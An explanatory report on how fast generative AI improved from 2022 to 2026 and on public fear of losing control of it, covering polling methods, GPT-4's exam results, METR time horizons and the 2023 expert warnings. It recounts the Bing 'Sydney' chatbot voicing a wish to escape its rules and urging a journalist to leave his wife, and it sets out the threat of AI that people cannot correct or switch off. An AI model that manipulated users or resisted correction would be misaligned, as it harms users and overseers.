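# The speed of generative AI progress and public fear of losing control of it

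## The fear of losing control of AI before 2023, and how surveys measure it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, which answers typed questions in ordinary sentences. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and rivals soon released their own. AI had worked for years inside search engines, spam filters and online shops, mostly out of sight. NatCen (2025), a British social research institute, points out that people began to deal with AI directly when they used ChatGPT and its successors.

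A chatbot runs on a large language model. Engineers start with a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, and computers use an enormous amount of text to adjust those numbers gradually until the function predicts the next word well. Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text. Image generators learn in a similar way from captioned pictures. Nobody writes down the rules a model uses to produce an answer, and developers discover much of what a new model can do only by testing it.

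Generative AI systems improved quickly and in public view during 2023, and pollsters recorded a jump in worry about AI. The timing alone doesn't show that the improvement caused the worry. The fear of losing control of machines is much older than chatbots, people mean different things by it, and polls measure it imperfectly.

### Three things people mean

Loss of control, in its broadest sense, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems or their development. The term covers at least three separate fears. The first is of a runaway system, an AI that acts against its operators' wishes and that they cannot correct or switch off in time. The second is of outpaced institutions, where AI systems do what their makers intend but competing developers move faster than legislatures, courts and regulators can respond. The third is of being shut out, where a few companies and governments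 decide how AI will affect everyone's life and ordinary people have no say.

One of these fears can come true without the others. An AI system that obeys its operators can still arrive before the law is ready for it, and the people running a slow, tightly regulated program can still ignore the public. The fears also depend on speed to different degrees. The fear that institutions will fall behind is directly about speed. Speed affects the fear of runaway systems less directly, because a hurried developer has less time to test. People who feel shut out might feel no better if AI development took twice as long.

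### An old fear

The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) is the classic statement of the fear of runaway systems. Wiener argued that a machine can do more than its makers put into it, citing a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Because a machine works faster than the people who watch over it, he wrote, they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's argument is about how fast a machine runs, so it needs a further step before it applies to the complaint people made in 2023, which was about how fast new and better machines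 appeared.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an improved version, which could build a further one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two other fears in terms that still largely apply. He wrote that social scientists and managers worried that technology kept changing faster than people and social systems could adapt, while radical critics thought the rate of change was irrelevant because technology already dominated modern life. Winner himself doubted that "change" was the best starting point, since even if no further breakthrough ever came, "we would still face a host of problems". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale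 risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers. The letter called for research into making AI robust and beneficial but, unlike the institute's 2023 pause letter, did not ask anyone to stop building it.

By then the fear had also become more common in the press. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI from 30 years of the *New York Times* and paid three people to label each one. The share of AI articles that voiced a fear of losing control, in the sense of runaway systems, more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. However, the collection contained only 231 mentions of this fear, and one labeler's vote was enough to count a mention. Optimistic articles also outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or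 three to one throughout the period. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so the rise was probably not limited to one newspaper.

### What the public thought before ChatGPT

The most useful American baseline is a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. According to the Center's *Executive summary*, 2,000 adults answered between 6 and 14 June 2018, and the results were published in January 2019. Respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, including translation, spam filtering and the diagnosis of skin cancer, then said whether they supported developing it. The Center's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. The choice of examples may have raised support.

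Earlier in the questionnaire each respondent had rated five out of 15 global risks, meaning events that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. They estimated how likely each was within ten years and scored its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* lists the averages, of which these are seven:

| Risk | Mean likelihood within ten years | Mean impact (0 to 4) |
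|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

Harm from AI tied with harm from synthetic biology as the least likely of all 15 risks, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower on impact. The percentages are not very reliable. Taken literally, they imply about eight global disasters in a decade, and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had drifted toward the middle answer on the scale. The ranking is more informative, though it probably reflects what was on people's minds more than any estimate of danger, since infectious disease also ranked near the bottom for likelihood, eighteen months before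 Covid-19. The averages also hide disagreement. Of the 573 people who rated AI, about 15% called the potential impact catastrophic, about 8% called it minimal, and another 15% did not know, according to the full distribution in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

Zhang and Dafoe suggested that the low ranking might mean either that the average American did not see AI as a serious global risk, or that people did worry, but about a time beyond the ten-year window. Survey answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human, support the second explanation. Some 34% expected such machines to be bad for humanity on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction; about 26% expected them to be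 good. But the median respondent gave the machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, inside the window, which weakens this explanation a little. Few people seem to have connected their fear to a date. People also had other worries about AI. When Zhang and Dafoe had them weigh 13 problems that AI might bring, surveillance came top and the failure of critical AI systems came last.

British respondents were gloomier, at least when the questions were blunter. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal showed 1,078 people eight statements about what AI might do. One was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people, which concerned 45% and excited 7%. More people thought this likely (30%) than unlikely (16%), although only about a fifth expected to feel the effects in their own lifetime. Even more people, 62%, disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When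 asked why, roughly 30% said that nobody sought or wanted their views. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Others thought the technology would go ahead whatever anyone did.

### Reading a poll about AI

A poll estimates what millions of people think from a few thousand answers, and the estimate is most reliable when everyone had a known chance of being selected. In a random-sample panel, the pollster chooses the members. NatCen, for instance, recruits its panel from people who took part in earlier random-sample studies, and interviews them by web and telephone. Members of an opt-in panel volunteer, usually online and for a small reward, and the pollster adjusts the results afterwards. For Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people, matched them down to 2,000 by gender, age, race and education, and then weighted the answers so that underrepresented groups counted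 for more (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix A*).

Such adjustments correct for traits the pollster knows about, but not for whatever makes someone join an online panel. In polls about AI, ease with computers is an obvious possible source of bias. Kelley, Yang and colleagues polled 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019 and warned in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021) that their online panels did not represent whole populations, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

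Most AI polling has this weakness or a worse one. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023 in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* Of the 112 studies they could classify by sampling method, 18% used random samples and 43% used online volunteers without any adjustment. They also cite Pew Research Center work in which 4 to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls gave bogus answers. Bogus answers at that rate would hardly affect a majority, but they could noticeably shift a figure like the 12% who chose "extremely bad".

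For a random sample, the margin of error describes how far chance alone is likely to move a result:

margin of error = z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here n is the number of respondents, p is the share who gave a particular answer, and z depends on the confidence level, with 1.96 for the usual 95%. At that level, if a pollster drew many samples and worked out the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, where the margin is widest. For 1,000 respondents:

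1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 1.96 × 0.0158 = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way

For 11,000 respondents, roughly the size of Pew's larger polls on AI:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 11,000) = 1.96 × 0.0048 = 0.009, or 0.9 points either way

Eleven times as many people cut the error only to about a third, because n sits under a square root.

Comparing two polls combines the uncertainty of both. A change must exceed about 4.4 points between two samples of 1,000, or about 1.3 points between two samples of 11,000, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Margins are wider for subgroups because they include fewer people. Zhang and Dafoe had 176 respondents aged 73 or older, which gives a margin of plus or minus 7.4 points. Weighting usually widens all of these margins somewhat, and for an opt-in panel the formula doesn't account for bias in who volunteered.

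The best way to see whether opinion has changed is a repeated survey, which puts the same question to a new sample of the same population. Dreksler and colleagues found few of these. Germany had a monthly one from 2020 to 2024, with 1,000 respondents each time, but they knew of none in the United States. This slightly understates the American evidence, since Pew had been repeating one question since 2021. That year, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the research group AI Impacts. Dreksler and colleagues also caution that a poll taken just after a big news story may record a reaction that fades.

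People can understand the same survey question differently from one poll to the next. In 2018, 64% of the Americans Zhang and Dafoe surveyed thought that social robots used AI, and only 36% thought that Google Search did. Someone who pictured a robot on hearing "AI" in 2018 may have pictured ChatGPT five years later. A shift in the answers may therefore reflect both a change in how people feel about AI and a change in what they think it is.

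A question's wording can change a poll's result by far more than the margin of error. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) polled 2,519 Americans in October 2025, 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% called it that risky for the average American. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association poll in which 36% of the British public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. That is three times the 12% of Americans who chose the worst outcome two years later. The polls covered different countries, but the questions also differed, and agreeing that a threat exists is easier than picking extinction from a list of outcomes.

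Headlines about "fear of AI" can rest on survey questions that measure different things. Pew's question measures general worry, which might come from job losses or fake videos as easily as from runaway systems. In a pace question, respondents say whether AI is developing too fast, or whether someone should slow or pause it. This type of question comes closest to measuring the fear that institutions can't keep up. In a control question, respondents say whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity.

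The answer options also affect survey results. In a British government survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would suggest two pessimists for every optimist and leave out the largest group. Only 11% of the questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database let people answer "I don't know". Yet 18% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents chose that option when asked what very advanced AI would do to humanity, and without it many of them would presumably have picked another answer. Only 4% of the questions in the database were about emotions, while 88% were about knowledge, beliefs and judgments. Much of what polls present as fear of AI is therefore an opinion about risk, which people can hold without feeling afraid.

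## What AI systems gained in 2023 and how quickly the public met them

OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, and its success seems to have surprised the company, according to a news story that the programmer Willison (2023) summarized. The chatbot had a million users within five days of its release (Bove, 2023).

By early February 2023, news outlets were reporting that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users and calling it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The Reuters article *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) attributes the number to the investment bank UBS, which used data from the web traffic company Similarweb to estimate how many people used ChatGPT during January. The think tank ITIF (2023) gives UBS's figure for the end of December as 57 million, and notes that TikTok took about nine months to reach 100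 million users and Instagram two and a half years.

Two people with inside knowledge gave much lower figures in the story Willison read. They said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day, whereas ITIF reported 13 million daily users. Willison trusted the insiders more because Similarweb relies partly on data from browser extensions. Their figure is probably safer, and it still means that tens of millions of people tried an unfamiliar kind of software within about nine weeks. In November 2023, OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users.

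### The releases of 2023

| Date | Release or announcement |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, its rival chatbot |
| 7 February | Microsoft announces a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing |
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA, a language model for researchers |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, introduces its chatbot Claude |
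| 30 March | AutoGPT appears |
| 11 and 18 July | Anthropic releases Claude 2; Meta and Microsoft introduce Llama 2 |
| October | OpenAI introduces DALL-E 3, an image generator |
| 6 December | Google DeepMind introduces Gemini |

Microsoft first opened the Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers, and some of them published conversations that had gone badly wrong. In the best known, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose exchanged messages with it for about two hours. The replies gave the chatbot's name as Sydney, expressed a wish to be free of Microsoft's rules, professed love for Roose and urged him to end his marriage. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five exchanges. The transcript is evidence that one of the world's largest companies had released a product to the public without knowing what it would write. It isn't evidence that the software wanted anything,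 since a model that continues text will readily continue a conversation about hidden desires. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so some people had used that model about five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

AutoGPT was a free program built around OpenAI's models. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model to break the goal into steps, carry out each one and decide what to do next, with little or no further human input. It often got stuck in loops, but it gave the public an early example of an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions by itself. Agents are much closer than chatbots to what people picture when they fear a runaway system.

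AI-generated images and voices improved in the same months. In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool, and within days people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities. In March many people mistook a Midjourney image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat for a photograph. In April an anonymous producer released a song that imitated the singers Drake and The Weeknd, and in May a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly unsettled the stock market. The speed of this progress is hard to state because nobody measured it with anything comparable to exam scores, but anyone with a phone could see it, including people who had never used a chatbot.

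### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

GPT-3.5 was the family of models behind ChatGPT at its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with GPT-4 on exams written for people. OpenAI did not train either model specifically for the exams. A minority of the questions had turned up in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI also ran each exam without them and reported the lower score. These are some of the results, as percentiles, meaning the share of human test-takers who scored lower:

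| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for lawyers) | 10th | 90th |
| GRE quantitative (graduate school admission) | 25th | 80th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 99th |
| SAT math (college admission) | 70th | 89th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP English Literature (advanced high school) | 8th to 22nd | 8th to 22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

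The gains were large but uneven. On the AMC 10, a high school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, slightly below GPT-3.5's 36.

GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the share of correct answers rose from 70.0% to 86.4%, so errors fell by more than half. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. The biggest jump, from 57.1% to 92.0% on grade-school mathematics problems, is the least trustworthy because OpenAI had put some of that benchmark's practice problems into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also lists step-by-step prompting for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5 on this benchmark.

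Ordinary users would have noticed a smaller but still clear difference. OpenAI took 5,214 requests that people had typed into its products, generated an answer to each from both models, and asked paid raters which they preferred, without telling them which model had produced which answer. The raters preferred the answer from GPT-4, the newer model, 70.2% of the time.

### What survives of the bar exam result

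The bar exam score became the most famous of these. Martínez (2024) pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that no other exam on OpenAI's list showed a rise as large as the bar exam's 80 percentile points. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and GPT-3.5 scored 213. Half the exam's points are for multiple-choice questions and half are for essays.

OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and the organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez found that the figure likely came from an unofficial conversion based on the February sitting in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Under the conversion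 for a July sitting, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

Even the July group includes repeaters, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates alone. The method assumes that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and asks how far GPT-4's score lies from the average:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

First-time candidates score about 287.6 on average. Martínez inferred the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, from New York's pass rate, and the resulting table implies a value of about 35. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore about 0.30 standard deviations above the mean ((298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30), and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

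GPT-4 ranks lower still when compared only with people who passed. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and the other 69% pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time candidates, so it beat (62 − 31) / 69, or about 45%, of those who passed.

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figure | 10th | 90th | not given |
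| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%. The essay score is less reliable because the lawyers who graded the essays had no official rubric or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew a machine had written them. The researchers who ran the original test reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* However, their paper mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote, and Martínez's argument about who takes the February exam is hard to refute.

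Most of the gain holds up despite all this. Measured against first-time candidates, GPT-4 scored 60 percentile points above GPT-3.5, compared with the 80 that OpenAI's figures imply. The more practical result, that GPT-4 passed, is even more certain. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* notes that it cleared even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 115 from the essays to reach 273, and about 95% of first-time candidates do better than that. Its pass would be wrong only if the graders had greatly overscored its essays. GPT-3.5 scored 213, well below the pass mark in every jurisdiction.

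The headline overstated GPT-4's performance relative to lawyers much more than it overstated the software's improvement. People worried about their own jobs had reason to care about the comparison with lawyers, but only the improvement is relevant to the speed of progress.

### Three speeds

People who say that AI is moving fast may mean how much each model improves on the last, how quickly people adopt the models, or how often companies release them. These diverged in 2023, though the news often presents them together.

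ChatGPT spread very quickly, although its underlying model was not much of an improvement. OpenAI said at launch that this model, GPT-3.5, had finished training in early 2022. It was not clearly ahead of its rivals. On the seven benchmarks in the technical report, GPT-3.5 beat the best language model from outside OpenAI on two, tied on one and lost on four. Some of the strongest rivals were Google models that the public could not use. OpenAI had mainly added a free web page and trained the model to hold a conversation.

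Releases came quickly too, but most of them added little to what the best AI systems could do. Bard, Claude and Llama 2 brought competitors closer to OpenAI or made similar abilities available to more people. No rival clearly overtook GPT-4 during the rest of 2023. The best publicly available text model barely changed after March, but someone reading the news could easily have mistaken nine months of announcements for accelerating progress.

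How much each model improves on the last bears most directly on the fear of runaway systems. How quickly companies release models and people adopt them matters more for the fear that institutions will fall behind, because a school or a regulator has to deal with whatever millions of people are using, whether or not it is the best model.

### Time horizons, 2022 to 2026

Exam scores are a poor ruler for progress over several years, because a model that already gets 90% right has little room to improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the length of tasks as its measure. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run AI agents on the same tasks several times each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success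 to the time a person needs. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% chance of success at that length describes the tasks as a group, not each task. METR initially estimated the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

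| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, including the range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data, also puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes. The 59-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), an account of METR's original research. METR warns that its older tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from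 a new, harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used to update the record in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

When METR introduced the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The difference is larger than it sounds, because doublings compound:

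growth in a year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10-fold. If the older seven-month trend had continued from 59 minutes in March 2025, the best models would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026 instead of 27 hours.

Several critics doubt that these hours mean much outside the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score every task automatically, that few tasks penalize mistakes, and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. The evidence from real work is also less impressive than the chart. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These agents therefore succeed about half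 the time on tasks of a few hours, well short of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a much wider gap for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and argues that it is growing.

Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Another part arises because METR uses tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of the results useful. The chart therefore covers well-defined technical work and may exaggerate how quickly AI is catching up with people in other jobs. This matters less when comparing 2023 with later years, because GPT-4's four minutes came from the same sort of task.

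### Unusually fast, or suddenly visible?

There is a good case that progress was unusual around the start of 2023. An increase from 30 seconds to 4 minutes is eightfold, or three doublings, which would take 21 months at the long-run pace. The public saw that increase in the 104 days between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI's later data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also make GPT-4 look exceptional. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in these data. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from further training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before answering. Some researchers suspect that the small difference is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Even AI researchers, who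 had followed language models for years, shortened their forecasts of human-level AI in 2023, and the pause letter applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The 104 days between the two launches make progress look faster than it was, though. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The company then spent months testing and adjusting it. Most of the capability gain that people saw in the spring of 2023 had therefore happened in 2022, before the public could see it.

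OpenAI had partly predicted the jump in ability that looked abrupt to outsiders. It trained small models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, fitted a curve to their results and extended it. The curve for prediction error had the form L = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training, c is the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and b come from the fit. It forecast GPT-4's error accurately, and a similar curve forecast most of its results on programming problems. OpenAI acknowledged that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

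METR (2026) also describes the trend from 2019 to 2025 as smooth, with no special break at GPT-4, although the part before GPT-4 rests on only three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Growth accelerated later. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, puts growth at roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

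GPT-4 was a big step, but by this measure AI improved more slowly in 2023 than in 2025 or 2026. The year stands out more for how many people saw a capable AI system for the first time, and how soon they then saw a better one. If people respond to the rate of improvement, public worry should have climbed faster in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023. If they were responding mostly to a first encounter, worry should have jumped in 2023 and then risen slowly or leveled off, however quickly the models improved.

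## How researchers' warnings reached the public in 2023

Most people presumably judged the speed of AI from using a chatbot or from the news, not by comparing exam scores. In the spring of 2023, the news carried a series of warnings from people who built AI systems or had spent their careers studying them. Four became famous within about nine weeks: an open letter, a resignation, a Senate hearing and a one-sentence statement.

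### The four warnings

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), better known as the pause letter, appeared in late March, about two weeks after GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. They described an "out-of-control race" between companies to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They also asked whether people should build minds that might outnumber and replace them, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". In about two pages, they raised fears that AI systems would escape control, that institutions couldn't keep up and that people would be shut out of the decisions.

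During the six-month pause proposed in the open letter, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that new systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make companies liable for harm. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it didn't want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

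Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter, including Elon Musk and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565 signatories. Musk drew the most press coverage, but the scientists who signed probably did more for the letter's credibility. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook.

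Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, hadn't signed. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google after about a decade and was warning about the technology he had helped invent. The article implied that he had left to criticize Google. Hinton corrected this in a tweet the same day, saying he had left to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company, which had "acted very responsibly" (quoted in Hypebeast, *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, 2023).

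Hinton's reasons were largely about speed. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people. Now he thought they were close to doing so. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told *MIT Technology Review*, according to Fortune (2023). He told the *New York Times* to compare AI five years earlier with AI now and "propagate it forwards", as quoted in The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the "Godfather of AI," leave Google?* (2023). Two days later, at a conference that MIT Sloan covered, he said he was "sounding the alarm", though he doubted that anyone could limit AI's development.

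On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. Altman then suggested that the government license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. He said that people were anxious about how AI could change their lives, and added, "We are, too." In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he called them "rightly anxious".

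Altman was vaguer about the dangers. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not about employment and that he still hadn't named it. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways.

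The senators talked about speed more than the witnesses did. Josh Hawley said the hearing couldn't have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness", and took this as a sign of how rapidly it was changing. ChatGPT's sudden fame was better evidence of fast adoption than of fast improvement. Richard Durbin worried about Congress itself, saying that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down and that it would have to scramble to keep up.

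The extinction statement followed on 30 May. In 22 words, it called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

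| Warning | Date in 2023 | On speed | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | late March | Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for six months |
| Hinton's resignation | 1 May | Machines may overtake people far sooner than he had expected | Worry about it; he doubted that limits would work |
| Altman's testimony | 16 May | Rules must adapt to a rapidly evolving field | Licenses and tests above a capability threshold |
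| Extinction statement | 30 May | Nothing | Make the risk a global priority |

Of the four warnings, only the pause letter was a request to slow down. The extinction statement, the most alarming, doesn't mention speed, which may be why the heads of the companies developing AI fastest could sign it. People who became frightened after reading about it had learned that experts feared extinction, but might have learned nothing about how quickly AI was improving.

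### The argument in steps

None of these texts contains a complete argument. Taken together they suggest one, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities quickly and may soon outdo people at most intellectual work.
2. Companies and countries are competing, so whoever slows down alone expects to fall behind.
3. Developers don't understand in detail how their systems work. They can't reliably predict what a new system will do, or confirm that it is pursuing the goals they intended.
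4. If a system is more capable than people and pursues different goals, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off.
5. Such a loss of control could be permanent, and in the worst case everyone would die.

By May 2023 there was decent evidence for the first three steps. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 on most exams, Google had rushed out a rival to ChatGPT, and Microsoft had released a chatbot that told a journalist it loved him. The fourth step was mostly theory. It also depends least on speed, because a machine that people couldn't switch off would be just as dangerous if it had taken 50 years to build. Speed mainly affects whether anyone solves the problem in step three before step four matters.

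A person could believe that AI was moving dangerously fast without expecting it to escape human control, or the other way round. Marcus was close to the first view. He told the senators that AI was "moving incredibly fast" and compared existing systems to bulls in a china shop, but thought human-level AI might be 50 years away. In the meantime, he worried about persuasive lies, bad medical advice and companies that asked the public to trust them.

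### Are present harms the real problem?

The first work cited in the pause letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four objected to the letter and within days published a reply through Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argued that AI was already causing harm, and that the harm came from the people and companies deploying it, not from imagined digital minds. They cited the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In their view, talk of all-powerful AI diverted attention from these harms and flattered the companies responsible.

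They also rejected the pause letter's framing of speed. They wrote that nothing obliges society to run the AI race, so its choices are not limited to how fast to run. The radical critics Langdon Winner described in 1977 had taken much the same view.

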